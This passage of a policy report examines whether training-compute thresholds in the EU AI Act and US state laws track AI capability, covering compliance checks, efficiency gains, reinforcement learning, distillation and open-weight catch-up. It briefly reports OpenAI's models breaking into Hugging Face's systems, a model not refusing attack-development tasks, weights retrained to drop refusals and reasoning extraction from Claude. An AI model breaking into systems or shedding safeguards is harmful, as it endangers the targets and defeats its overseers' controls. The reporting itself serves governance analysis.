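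The Commission can demand information and evaluate a model itself. It could compare a developer's hardware-based and model-based estimates with each other and with the energy used. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a smaller gap would prove little, and a company trying to stay under a threshold would seldom need to understate its compute by anything close to a factor of ten. The developer also supplies the numbers being compared, so a company that invented a consistent set would pass.

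Regulators could also look for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This would catch some false reports, but it would also flag every developer that has found a more efficient way to train. Investigators would then have to examine the training method to tell these cases apart.

Cloud companies have better evidence because their billing records show which chips a customer used and for how long. Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as ready to use. In tests, software that examined power use and network traffic identified AI training with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it against customers trying to disguise their work. A developer could also split its training between cloud companies or use its own data centres. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would often need foreign help or the developer's consent to get the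 records.

Employees can see things that these checks would miss, and EU law protects those who report breaches of the AI Act. A tamper-resistant counter on the chip would be a more direct solution. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track floating-point operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and the chip's control software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop a secure version, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

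## How far can better training methods replace training compute?

A developer that gets more capability out of each operation can stay below a compute threshold without settling for a weaker model. Training methods are improving fast enough that matching today's best model will probably take much less compute in two years. But by then, competitors who combine the same methods with more compute will have better models.

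### How researchers measure efficiency

Researchers express gains in algorithmic efficiency as a multiplier. If a new method gets the same result with a third of the compute, the gain is threefold. A developer who adopts that method and keeps compute the same gets roughly the model that would previously have required three times as much compute.

One way to estimate the yearly rate of improvement is to pick a level of capability, find the model that reached it with the least compute in each period, and measure how quickly that compute falls. Few models sit at the same level, so a single pair can distort the result. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI's 2026 review of the estimates, gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and roughly matched it with around a fifth of the compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall by a factor of more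 than 200 million in a year. Another way is to fit an equation relating capability, compute and date to many models at once. This uses more of the data, but the estimate will be wrong if the equation doesn't describe the relationship correctly.

For some time, the standard figure was threefold a year, from a 2024 study of pre-training led by Anson Ho. With updated data, its 95% interval runs from 1.5× to 64×. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, raised the central estimate to sixfold. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability scale and used this equation:

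capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the return on extra compute, and b rises as methods improve. The team estimated k at 0.168 on average by comparing Llama models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 each year. This result depends heavily on k. Estimating k from the Llama 2 models alone gives a factor of 4, and from the Llama 3.1 models alone a factor of 20. The full range is 1 to 50.

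The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has the highest estimate. It tracks the least compute used to reach each capability level. The 60× figure depends on subjective weights for those levels, and the median across levels is 16× a year. The compute figures come from Epoch AI, whose individual estimates can be off by a factor of 3 to 31, so part of the apparent progress may be error.

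Epoch AI's review estimates progress at about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. It presents this as a best guess, because too few developers publish their post-training compute to measure a trend. Ho also wrote the review, so three of these estimates share an author. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns that similar figures can measure different things, such as efficiency gains in training models in one case and in running finished models in another.

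*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published by the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026, found much slower progress. Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author trained small models with a representative public method and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of about 15, or 1.57× a year, far less than the 44 expected from multiplying the two. The experiment tested only public methods and left out synthetic data and post-training. Its largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU's threshold.

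### Gains that appear only at scale

That small size may explain much of the difference. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study implied for 2012 to 2023. They started from an LSTM, the language model design that the transformer replaced, and tested the main improvements made since. At small scale, the combined gain was about eightfold, and it stayed under a hundredfold after they added published estimates for changes they had not tested.

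But the transformer's advantage grew with compute. By Epoch AI's reading of the results, it needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the curves a long way, to 2023 training budgets about 100,000 times larger than any they used to train an LSTM, and got a total gain of 3,360×. Switching to transformers contributed 352×. Another 3.7× came from correcting the balance between model size and training data, because developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they were trained on. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the total.

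If this holds, models near the legal thresholds are big enough to get the full benefit of such changes, while small developers' models are not. But leading developers already use transformers and can't save compute by adopting them again. Gundlach and colleagues show how much the choice of baseline matters, using a series of ever larger transformers that all share the same mixture-of-experts design. Their efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at a constant factor of two when measured against ordinary transformers. Some of the measured yearly progress may therefore come from growing compute, and a developer who stopped at a threshold would lose that part.

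Data improvements could work the opposite way. The Dwarkesh Podcast article suggests that careful filtering may help small models most, because large ones can train on more low-quality text without harm. Nobody has yet run an experiment large enough to settle either question.

### What a fixed threshold loses each year

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and fall below the EU's threshold about a month later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes the same calculation in chips: a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024.

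The table applies each estimate to a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today. The sources did not all calculate their ranges in the same way.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range | Compute needed after two years | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast, small models | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× | 4.1 × 10^25 | 5.1 years |
| Ho's 2024 study | 3× | 1.5–64× | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
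| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 1–50× | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| Epoch AI's review | 10× | 2–50× | 10^24 | 1 year |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 2–200×, around an overall guess of 20× | 3.9 × 10^23 | 10 months |

A developer may have more room to improve than these averages suggest. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. After allowing for release date and developer, it found that models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th. A developer couldn't close all of that gap by trying harder. The study measured capability with a single benchmark, MMLU-Pro, which may suit some models better than others. It also calculated compute from parameters and tokens alone, so a model that learned from a stronger teacher looks more efficient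 than it was.

A developer that stops increasing its training compute at a threshold still falls behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at fivefold a year. With efficiency also improving sixfold a year, effective compute grows 30-fold a year at the frontier and sixfold for a developer that holds its compute constant. That developer needs about 1.9 years to make the progress that the frontier makes in one, or about 2.5 years if efficiency improves only threefold a year.

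Results on the capability scale are similar. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone would add about 0.3 points a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. Leading models gained 0.55 points a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A developer who stopped adding compute would keep improving, but at little more than half the pace of leading models.

### Why a small amount of RL can help so much

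Reinforcement learning (RL) offers a quicker gain than further pre-training on some tasks. Suppose a developer has finished pre-training and has 10% more compute available. Under the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos used for their fine-tuning proposal, putting it into more pre-training would lower the model's loss by about 1.4%, not much more than chance variation. That improvement would also be spread across all the kinds of text the model predicts, most of which have nothing to do with solving hard problems.

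Suppose the developer spends the compute on RL instead, and the model already solves a certain kind of mathematics problem 10% of the time. If it makes 16 attempts at a problem, there is an 81% chance that at least one is right. A program checks the answers, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. After thousands of problems, the model uses by default an approach it previously used only occasionally. It doesn't have to learn mathematics from scratch, because it already did so in pre-training.

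The method needs a strong base model. If the model solved such problems only once in 10,000 tries, 16 attempts would almost always fail and training would have nothing to reinforce. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) examined this starting point in small models trained on puzzles, with up to 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP of pre-training. At each size, models with more pre-training still performed better after fine-tuning, just before RL began.

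In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with RL on 48,000 mathematics problems and compared its solutions with the base model's on 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, which fits the idea that RL concentrates the model on approaches it already has. But about 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that never appeared in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. These strategies may not be new abilities, since 16 attempts will usually miss a strategy that the base model uses 2% of the time.

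The gains did not carry over reliably to other subjects. When Cheng and colleagues trained a Gemma model on the same problems, its scores on many tasks outside mathematics moved in the opposite direction from Qwen's. A developer who replaces pre-training with RL may therefore match a larger model in programming or mathematics but not in other subjects.

### The 2024 and 2025 comparisons

The best-known evidence that RL produces large gains for little compute comes from Epoch AI's article with Google DeepMind, which compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, an early reasoning model. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. The article estimates that the reasoning training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, and argues that using the same compute for more pre-training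 would have made almost no difference.

The article notes that OpenAI has not published o1's compute or confirmed that it started from GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* has since reported that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base. Part of the gain attributed to training in the comparison also came from longer reasoning on each question, which training thresholds don't count.

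DeepSeek's R1-Zero gives a cleaner before-and-after comparison. It scored 10% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, when RL began and 71% after 8,000 steps. The amount of compute this took is less clear. Epoch AI's article puts it at a fifth of the base model's pre-training compute, while *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 3.75%, based on 100,000 chip-hours of RL.

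Differences in chip utilization can't explain the gap. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5% to 20% of their peak speed in RL, against 15% to 35% in pre-training, so a share based on chip-hours would normally overstate RL's share of operations. Which figure is used can determine whether a model is covered. The earlier example, with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, exceeded the EU's threshold when RL added a fifth, but would stay below it, at 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP, if RL added 3.75%.

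### RL's growing share of the total

Compute for reinforcement learning (RL) has grown quickly. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* described spending on RL as generally small beside pre-training. But Khatri and colleagues report that RL compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3, with a similar jump from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Epoch AI's article with Google DeepMind put the growth at tenfold every three to five months. That rate could not last long, because at tenfold every four months, RL would go from a tenth of pre-training compute to a hundred times as much within a year. Once RL takes up most of a training budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does.

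Leading developers rarely publish how they divide compute between pre-training and post-training. The clearest figures for 2026 come from Cursor, a programming-tools company that builds on other developers' models. According to the agency Digital Applied, Cursor spent more compute on post-training Composer 1.5 than was used to pre-train its base model. Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. About 85% of its total compute went into Cursor's own post-training and RL, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026). If that total includes Moonshot's training, Cursor used between five and six times as much compute as Moonshot used to train the base model. A specialised programming model is probably an extreme case, but it shows that post-training and RL can use more compute than pre-training.

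The EU and the American states count RL by the same developer toward their thresholds, so this growth leaves less compute for pre-training. A developer staying under 10^26 FLOP can pre-train with up to 9.1 × 10^25 FLOP if RL takes a tenth as much compute as pre-training, 5 × 10^25 if the two are equal, and 1.5 × 10^25 if RL is 85% of the total. A developer who wants to use a lot of RL below a threshold therefore has to start from a weaker base model, which limits how much RL can achieve.

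### Signs of flattening returns

Khatri and colleagues studied how RL's returns change with scale, using more than 400,000 chip-hours in total. They found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

score = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

R0 is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C is the RL compute used so far, Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A model that starts at 10% with a ceiling of 61% and a B of 1 scores about 36% at Cmid, 51% at four times Cmid, and 58% at sixteen times Cmid. The second fourfold increase adds less than half as much as the first.

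Better RL methods can raise the ceiling and postpone the flattening. In one test, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A larger model also had a higher ceiling, but larger models take more compute to pre-train. The study's longest run used a model with 8 billion parameters, far smaller than those near the legal thresholds.

Cheng and colleagues ran training for almost twice as long as the period they had used to fit their curves. A model trained only on mathematics kept improving steadily with each doubling of compute, while one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off. The two curves had been almost identical until then, so a developer can't tell from the early part of a run whether the gains will continue.

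Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, is pessimistic about reinforcement learning (RL) in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* counters that the data on scaling RL are thin and that RL has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. Frontier results don't show a slowdown so far. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. But the index can't separate the effect of RL from the effects of better data, larger base models or longer reasoning. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, found that gains increasingly came from post-training, while more compute for initial training continued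 to help.

Scaling up post-training takes time as well as money and chips. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* points out that developers need time to run many experiments and build a large supply of high-quality tasks. Cursor itself returned to pre-training after Composer 2.5, announcing that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

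### How long a threshold keeps its meaning

A fixed compute threshold becomes a poor marker of capability fairly quickly. At a threefold yearly gain in training efficiency, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP when the EU passed the AI Act in 2024 took about 10^24 two years later. If better pre-training were the only cause, regulators could lower the threshold from time to time. Epoch AI and its co-authors argue that RL makes this harder, because an operation spent on RL can add much more capability than one spent on pre-training, and nobody knows how many pre-training operations it is worth.

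Growth in compute, by contrast, is a reason to raise the threshold. As training runs get larger, a fixed threshold covers more models, including many that are no longer near the frontier. Ansari notes that the AI Act has no formula for updating the threshold, so the Commission would have to choose between lowering it to keep covering models at a given level of capability and raising it to keep pace with the leading models.

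A compute threshold works better for identifying the leading models. Epoch AI and its co-authors expect the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing among the models trained with the most compute. The best evidence for this comes from Mertens and colleagues, who attribute 80% to 90% of the performance of the highest-scoring models to compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold at the frontier over the period they studied. Better methods mattered far more for small models. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach one modest score fell fiftyfold, to about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which is thousands of times lower than the EU's threshold.

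Their data end in March 2025, with GPT-4.5 as the top model, and their compute figures leave out reinforcement learning. Later that year OpenAI released GPT-5, which Epoch AI thinks used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but did better on many useful tasks, such as programming and search. So a newer model can overtake the previous leader with less compute, at least for a while. Epoch AI expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6.

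## Can distillation put strong abilities into models below the thresholds?

Distillation can bring a student model close to its teacher in mathematics and programming, even when the student's own training compute is well below a legal threshold. Students usually fall further behind on factual knowledge and unfamiliar tasks. Companies would make such models even without a law, because small models are fast and cheap to run, so a threshold can only add to an existing incentive.

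### What a student learns from

In ordinary pre-training, a model learns only which token came next in a text, such as "tea" in "She poured the tea". In distillation, a student model can instead be trained to match the probabilities a teacher model gives every possible next token, perhaps 40% for "tea", 30% for "coffee" and almost nothing for "gravel". The student then learns more from each word. In an early demonstration, DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI.

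This method requires the teacher's internal outputs, which companies rarely share. A developer without them can train the student on the teacher's written answers, as if they were ordinary text. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says that calling this "distillation" is inaccurate, but the usage has persisted.

The most useful answers include the teacher's reasoning. A student trained on the teacher's successful solutions skips much of the trial and error of reinforcement learning (RL). It also needs less compute because it is smaller and usually starts from a model that somebody has already pre-trained.

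### The compute behind one student

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 and several smaller models distilled from it. It made one of them by training Alibaba's open-weight, 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on R1's worked answers. Alibaba had pre-trained Qwen2.5 on about 18 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, which uses 37 billion parameters per token.

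| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba pre-trains Qwen2.5 | 6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek trains R1 | Epoch AI's estimate | 4 × 10^24 |
| R1 writes the answers | 2 × 37 billion × 4 billion | 3 × 10^20 |
| DeepSeek trains the student on them | 6 × 32 billion × 4 billion | 7.7 × 10^20 |

The EU would count every step except R1's own training. The American state laws would count Alibaba's pre-training and DeepSeek's training of the student, and perhaps the compute used to generate the answers. Under either approach, the total is about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the EU's threshold and 3.5% of California's. The compute DeepSeek added is also far too small to make DeepSeek the provider of a new model under the EU's one-third test.

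Adding R1's training compute to the student's would give 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, still below every threshold, so DeepSeek avoided no duties by distilling. The distillation itself used only about 0.02% of the student's compute. But the student took almost as much compute as its teacher overall, because Alibaba had already used so much in pre-training.

Meta's Llama 4 models are a clearer case of a teacher above a threshold and a student below it. According to Epoch AI, Meta distilled the smaller models from a larger one called Behemoth. Meta's published figures for Behemoth, 288 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens, imply about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute, about five times the EU's threshold. The same calculation for the mid-sized Maverick, with 17 billion active parameters and 22 trillion tokens, gives 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the threshold.

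### How close students get to their teachers

The models distilled from R1 show how much ability remains as the student model gets smaller. The compute figures below are estimated by applying the rule of thumb to Qwen2.5's pre-training. The scores are as listed by Epoch AI for two mathematics tests (AIME and MATH) and a science test (GPQA).

| Model | Approximate compute | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
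| R1 (teacher) | 4 × 10^24 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32 billion parameters | 3.5 × 10^24 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14 billion | 1.5 × 10^24 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7 billion | 7.6 × 10^23 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 1.6 × 10^23 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student uses a fifth of the teacher's compute and nearly matches it on MATH, but scores about 30% lower than the teacher on the two harder tests. The smallest student does little better on GPQA than the 25% it would get by guessing.

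Epoch AI thinks distillation can cut compute several-fold across a broad range of skills, and by much more on narrow ones, but it calls the evidence weak. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but its developers changed other things besides distillation. Judging by their speed, OpenAI's "mini" models seem to have several times fewer parameters than the full models, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 mini scored 148.7 on Epoch AI's capability index, close to the 150 that GPT-5 had scored seven months earlier but well below the full GPT-5.4's 156.1.

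If distillation cuts the compute needed fivefold, a capability that normally takes 10^26 FLOP would take 2 × 10^25, still twice the EU's threshold. If better training methods cut it by a further factor of three each year, it would reach the threshold in about seven and a half months. It could take longer, because estimates of yearly progress already include some of the benefit of distillation.

Models below the EU's threshold have become very capable. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. It scored 148.2 on the index, against about 126 for the first version of GPT-4, which took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. It also scored within two points of GPT-5, with overlapping margins of error. Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. These figures can't show how much of Kimi's efficiency came from other companies' models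 and how much from Moonshot's own methods.

### Where students fall short

Smaller models have fewer parameters to store facts in, and OpenAI's mini models often do worse on questions that depend on recall. Developers may also choose distillation data that suits well-known tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a pattern consistent with this in GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 91.4% on the well-known GPQA Diamond test, slightly above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5.

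*How far behind are open models?* found the same split across 17 benchmarks, with open models trailing closed ones by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Distillation is only one possible cause of this difference, because developers can tune any model toward published tests.

Copying answers is also a limited way to learn long tasks, because the teacher's answers show how to solve a problem but not how to recover from the mistakes the student will make. Epoch AI cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's view that broad reasoning ability usually takes large-scale RL. If so, a company with a good teacher would still have to pay for RL.

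### Distillation without permission

Anyone who can buy access to a model can collect its answers, and American companies accuse Chinese rivals of doing so against their terms of use. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in January 2025, soon after R1 came out. Anthropic later accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, 25 times what Epoch AI thinks it takes to distil R1.

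By July 2026 the US government was also making accusations. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training its new model, Kimi K3, on outputs from Anthropic's Fable, as reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The broadest accusation came in September, when NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the core of their development strategy. It described companies sharing premium subscriptions, using resellers to hide their identity and getting the models to reveal their reasoning.

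EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that nobody has published a measure of how much distillation helped. Epoch AI doubts that it could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute, which is roughly what many of these companies face. The agencies' "core" claim therefore goes further than the public evidence.

In October, Anthropic responded by preventing users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, because such edits could be used to extract reasoning (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Rivals can still buy conversations from third parties, which *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes as much harder to stop. China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models. *The Case for Distillation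 Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) supports the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which Congress had not passed by mid-November.

A compute threshold does little to prevent this copying. The American company can comply fully for its own model while the student model's developer, in another country, stays below the threshold. Companies could slow the copying more directly by reserving their strongest models for selected customers.

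### How soon frontier abilities spread

The time open-weight models take to match earlier closed ones is a rough measure of how quickly abilities spread. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this lag for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several newer estimates, and CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro.

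| Source | Ability | Lag | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | General, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | May 2026 |
| Epoch AI | General | 4 months | May 2026 |
| AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | July 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months | September 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |

The lag may not be steady. SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which a closed developer jumps ahead and others then catch up, partly through distillation. On SemiAnalysis's composite score, DeepSeek V3 nearly matched GPT-4o (94.1 to 95.5) about seven months after GPT-4o came out.

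Some models that are free to download are too large to run at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill the memory of about 44 top gaming cards even at four bits each. But in August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single card costing under $2,500 could run models matching the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the practical lag might be longer, because developers often tune small models toward benchmarks.

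Renting hardware avoids the problem. AISI estimates that a simulated network attack using 100 million tokens cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far in the attack, so the price difference overstates its advantage.

### Will cheap models catch up entirely?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the gap will eventually close even if leading developers keep spending more. They compare a leading developer with a "meek" one that never spends more than $1,000 on training. Both start with about 10^20 FLOP, and both follow this scaling law, where C is effective compute:

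loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Each year, chips deliver 1.4 times as much compute per dollar as the year before, and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective. Both developers get these gains, but the leader also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. With these values, the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years. By year ten, the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much as the meek developer, but the gap has fallen to 0.09. After twenty years it is 0.01. The gap shrinks because both models' losses approach the floor of 1.7.

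People who only want to run models should catch up sooner, since the price of a given level of performance has fallen at least ninefold a year. The best models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens narrowed the gap with the best models overall on the MMLU-Pro benchmark. But when Gundlach and colleagues compared models by size, the gap seemed to stay the same or grow, though they call those data inconclusive.

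They conclude that governments may have a "governance window" in which only a few organisations have the most capable models. After that, limits on total compute might not stop dangerous abilities from spreading, and regulators might have to look at data, algorithms or research breakthroughs instead.

The argument depends on models learning to predict a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it holds for RL or synthetic data, which can teach skills that the text doesn't contain. A tiny difference in loss can also correspond to a large difference in ability. For example, very few tokens in ordinary text involve arithmetic, but predicting them well requires knowing how to do arithmetic. In competitive settings such as hacking, a small advantage may decide who wins.

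The meek developer also may not get the full 2.8-fold yearly gain from algorithms. Gundlach's other 2025 paper, on the origins of algorithmic progress, found that most of the gain appears only at large scale, so a $1,000 model would improve more slowly than the argument assumes. The measured lag hasn't clearly shrunk either. Epoch AI's general estimate was about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, and it covers developers who spend far more than $1,000.

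### Dangerous abilities and lost safeguards

Hacking is the dangerous ability with the best test data. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no active defenders, so the result applies to small, poorly protected organisations. In October, Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before the fixes reached users.

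These assessments don't give the models' training compute, so they can't show whether a model below the EU's threshold could do the same. But AISI found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed the frontier in hacking by 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI estimates that leading open-weight models from those months, including DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, were trained with between 4 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Models at about half the EU's threshold were therefore probably less than a year behind in hacking. This doesn't extend to student models small enough to run on one gaming graphics card, which would probably struggle most with long attacks.

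The evidence on biology is thinner. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models, but CAISI didn't check whether the answers were right. Weak factual recall may limit small student models more in biology than in programming.

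Distillation doesn't reliably carry over a teacher's safeguards. Some are separate filters that screen questions and answers, and these stay with the teacher's owner. A student learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its training includes refusals. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved developing attacks for no stated reason. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

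The teacher's filters can still keep some skills out of the student. Anthropic blocks questions about advanced hacking, so a rival collecting Claude's answers would get few examples of it. The Decoder suggests this as one reason Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but never gained full control of a target in 41 tests. The leading American models did so in an average of 20. Moonshot may also have done less RL on hacking, and nobody outside the company has the training data to check.

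Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model. Anyone can copy the weights and train the model to stop refusing requests. TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since released Kimi K3's weights. Open weights also have benefits, including private use and independent safety research. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

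### What a threshold adds

Price already gives developers a strong reason to distil. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, says in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. A threshold changes which student model a developer trains only if the model customers want would otherwise exceed it.

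If the student model that best suited a company's customers would take 1.35 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the company could get just under the EU's threshold by cutting the training data by 27%. The model would be somewhat worse, but the company would avoid the systemic-risk duties for it unless the Commission designated it anyway. The company would still be distilling for commercial reasons, and the law would affect only the size of the training run.

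Under California's law, a company gains less from distillation if its teacher model exceeds the threshold, because training the teacher already makes the company a frontier developer. A company that relies on somebody else's teacher could gain more, but it usually distils because it lacks the compute to train an equal model. The campaigns that the American agencies describe began by late 2024, before the duties now in force in Europe and California applied.

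If thresholds were driving distillation, distilled models should cluster just below them rather than at the sizes that are cheapest to run. Maverick and the models distilled from R1 are well below the EU's threshold. Kimi K2.5 also appears to be well below it, at 58% of the threshold, though Epoch AI's estimate for that model could be off by a factor of ten.

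## How much can a model gain after it has been assessed?

A finished model can become more capable without any increase in its counted training compute. In hacking tests, giving the best models 20 times as many tokens per task raised the length of the tasks they could reliably complete from about 2 hours of human work to about 14. On other tasks, extra computation adds almost nothing. An assessment at release measures what the model can do with the amount of computation its testers chose, and users may later give it much more.

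### Ways to get more from a finished model

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes sequential inference scaling, in which the model reasons for longer, from parallel scaling, in which it makes many separate attempts. In parallel scaling, a majority vote, a test program or another model then picks the answer. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, a hundred independent attempts would almost always include a success. Real gains are usually smaller, because a model that fails once often fails again for the same reason, and a right answer among a hundred is useful only if somebody can recognise it.

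Tools and surrounding software can also improve a model's performance. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind point out that OpenAI's o3 did much better with tools, and that Claude Code made Anthropic's model much better at programming by connecting it to outside tools and databases. In a team of agents, one copy of a model might divide up a job, several others might do the parts, and another might check the result, which multiplies the computation used. The developer can also train the model further after release, and so can anyone else if the weights are open.

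### What inference is worth in training compute

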